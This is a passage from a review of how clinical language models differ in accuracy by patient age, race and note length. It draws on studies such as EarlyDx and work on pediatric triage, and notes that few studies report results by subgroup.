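Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. The full study behind *Instability Floors* (September 2026) ran each case ten times with identical wording. The main model's action differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. The rate ranged from 2.2% for decisions to move a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. These random changes can look like bias in a small audit, but they should mostly average out in a test as large as Omar's.

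### Accuracy by age on real records

*Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024) found some evidence that general-purpose models were less accurate for certain patients. GPT-4 and Llama 3 predicted a high risk of death more often for older and African American patients, yet had lower true positive rates for them. This is unusual, because flagging more patients normally catches more of those who die. It suggests that many of the extra flags went to patients who survived.

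The most informative recent results are those by age in *EarlyDx* (July 2026), the test of emergency diagnosis described earlier, because they allow a comparison between general-purpose models and one trained on a single hospital's records. The developers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on records of other patients at Beth Israel in Boston, where the test patients were also treated. Nemotron-550B and GLM-5.2 received no such training. Their F1 scores were:

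| | Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned in Boston | Nemotron-550B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 40 | 0.802 | 0.492 | 0.476 |
| Ages 41 to 60 | 0.785 | 0.375 | 0.374 |
| Ages 61 to 75 | 0.741 | 0.355 | 0.314 |
| 76 and over | 0.718 | 0.346 | 0.295 |
| Gap, youngest to oldest | 0.084 | 0.146 | 0.181 |
| White | 0.757 | 0.385 | 0.347 |
| Black | 0.791 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| Hispanic | 0.724 | 0.316 | 0.347 |
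| Asian | 0.756 | 0.372 | 0.365 |

The age gap was widest in the two models that were not trained on the Boston hospital's records, so that training did not create the gap. But these figures do not prove that local training narrows it, because the fine-tuned model scored much higher at every age, which leaves less room for scores to differ by age. Its distance from a perfect score grew by 42% from the youngest group to the oldest, compared with 29% for Nemotron and 35% for GLM. The models also differ in size and design. Testing Qwen3.5-4B by age before and after fine-tuning would be a cleaner comparison.

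The number of diagnoses that a model lists may also contribute to the gap. Zero-shot models, which are given no training examples for the task, usually listed more diagnoses than the hospital had recorded. GPT-5.5 listed 3.43 per patient and Claude Opus 4.8 listed 5.78, while the records had about 1.4. Each diagnosis that isn't in the record lowers the F1 score, and a longer medical history may lead a model to list more. Suppose a model lists an average of three diagnoses for younger patients and finds 1.0 of the 1.4 recorded, while for older patients it lists five and finds 1.2 of 1.7. It finds about 70% of the recorded diagnoses in both groups, but its F1 score is 0.45 for younger patients and 0.36 for older ones.

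GLM's scores for the four racial groups in the table were within 0.025 of each other. Nemotron scored lowest for Hispanic patients, but that score is based on fewer than 150 encounters. All the group scores for Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron are well above their headline scores in the same paper (0.51 and 0.25, respectively), while most of GLM's are close to or below its headline score of 0.37. The developers calculated the group scores on a subset of encounters, which may explain the mismatch. The scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing groups within one model.

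General-purpose models may have seen text from the Boston records during training. To check, the developers gave three models the first half of 200 radiology reports and asked them to continue each one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced a few ten-word sequences exactly, while Nemotron reproduced none. Memorised Boston notes are therefore unlikely to have caused Nemotron's age gap, though this test cannot rule out all exposure.

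Local training is no longer necessary for good average accuracy. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes written in the first 24 hours of a stay. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUC of 90.75% without any fine-tuning. GatorTron, whose pretraining data included MIMIC-III notes and which was then fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 87.97%. These averages do not show whether the models also differ in their gaps between groups.

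### Children, race and short notes

A model can also make age-related errors when it ranks patients of different ages against each other. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (August 2026) describes a language model that read notes on two children and chose the more urgent case. The model was right nearly 90% of the time when an infant was more urgent than an adolescent, but only about half the time, no better than chance, when the adolescent was more urgent. Calculating a separate AUC for each age group would not reveal this problem.

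Accuracy can look more even across age groups when each child is scored separately. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (February 2026), ChatGPT 4o assigned the correct urgency level to between 73% and 78% of children in every age group, while Grok 3 stayed below 50% in all of them. Nurses were right for 40% of children under two and 53% to 57% of older children, a wider age gap than either model had.

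Studies from 2026 have found few clear differences by race. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (June 2026) reports no significant racial differences in diagnostic accuracy for GPT-5 when it used text alone. With one type of prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate for Hispanic men than for White men (odds ratio 0.91), a drop of about two percentage points if accuracy were 60%. With another prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash was less accurate for Asian men than for Black men. The study made 108 racial comparisons for the text models, so about five significant results would be expected by chance alone.

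Model size may affect performance gaps between racial groups. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (October 2026), Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters performed consistently across racial groups when identifying symptoms in notes. A version with 3 billion parameters had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. However, several groups were very small, and a second test set included only one Asian and two Black patients.

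The length of a note can matter more than the patient's group. *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes* (August 2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings with those of human raters. The measure is weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

| | Agreement | Agreement | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 40: 0.82 | 40 and over: 0.87 | 0.39 |
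| Race | Non-White: 0.83 | White: 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Place of treatment | Inpatient: 0.83 | Outpatient: 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Length of note | Under 1,007 words: 0.72 | 1,007 words or more: 0.92 | 0.003 |

Short notes had the lowest agreement, probably because they contain less evidence. Older models with a 512-token limit had problems with long notes instead. If staff write less about some patients, a general-purpose model could therefore be less accurate for those patients, even though it can process the whole note and was not trained on that hospital's records.

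### How seldom studies report results by group

Most studies do not report enough to check whether a model performs worse for some groups of patients. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, published between 2019 and mid-2024, of models that summarised clinical text, most often radiology reports. Only four described their patients' demographics. Three of these gave sex, race and ethnicity, and the fourth gave only sex and age. Only two of the 30 studies reported performance for any subgroup, and none reported assessing bias.

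Half of the 30 studies used intensive care data, and half used MIMIC, which comes from one Boston hospital. The evidence therefore often comes from that hospital, even for general-purpose models. Only two studies tested a model on data from outside its training set. A model's summary can read well and still leave out a diagnosis, and unless studies report results by group, nobody can tell whether such omissions are more common for older or Black patients.

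*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (February 2026) compared seven models with emergency physicians on 39,375 real patients at a Greek hospital. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose the same urgency level as the physicians for 61.7% of patients. Despite the large sample, the planned subgroup analyses covered only the clinic to which patients were referred and whether the hospital admitted them, not age or race.

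Privacy rules can also prevent these checks. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* (2026) used notes on older patients in a secure research environment. The organisations responsible for the data did not let the researchers link patient identifiers to the notes, because this might have made patients identifiable. The researchers therefore could not compare the models' accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity, or check whether staff documented some groups differently.
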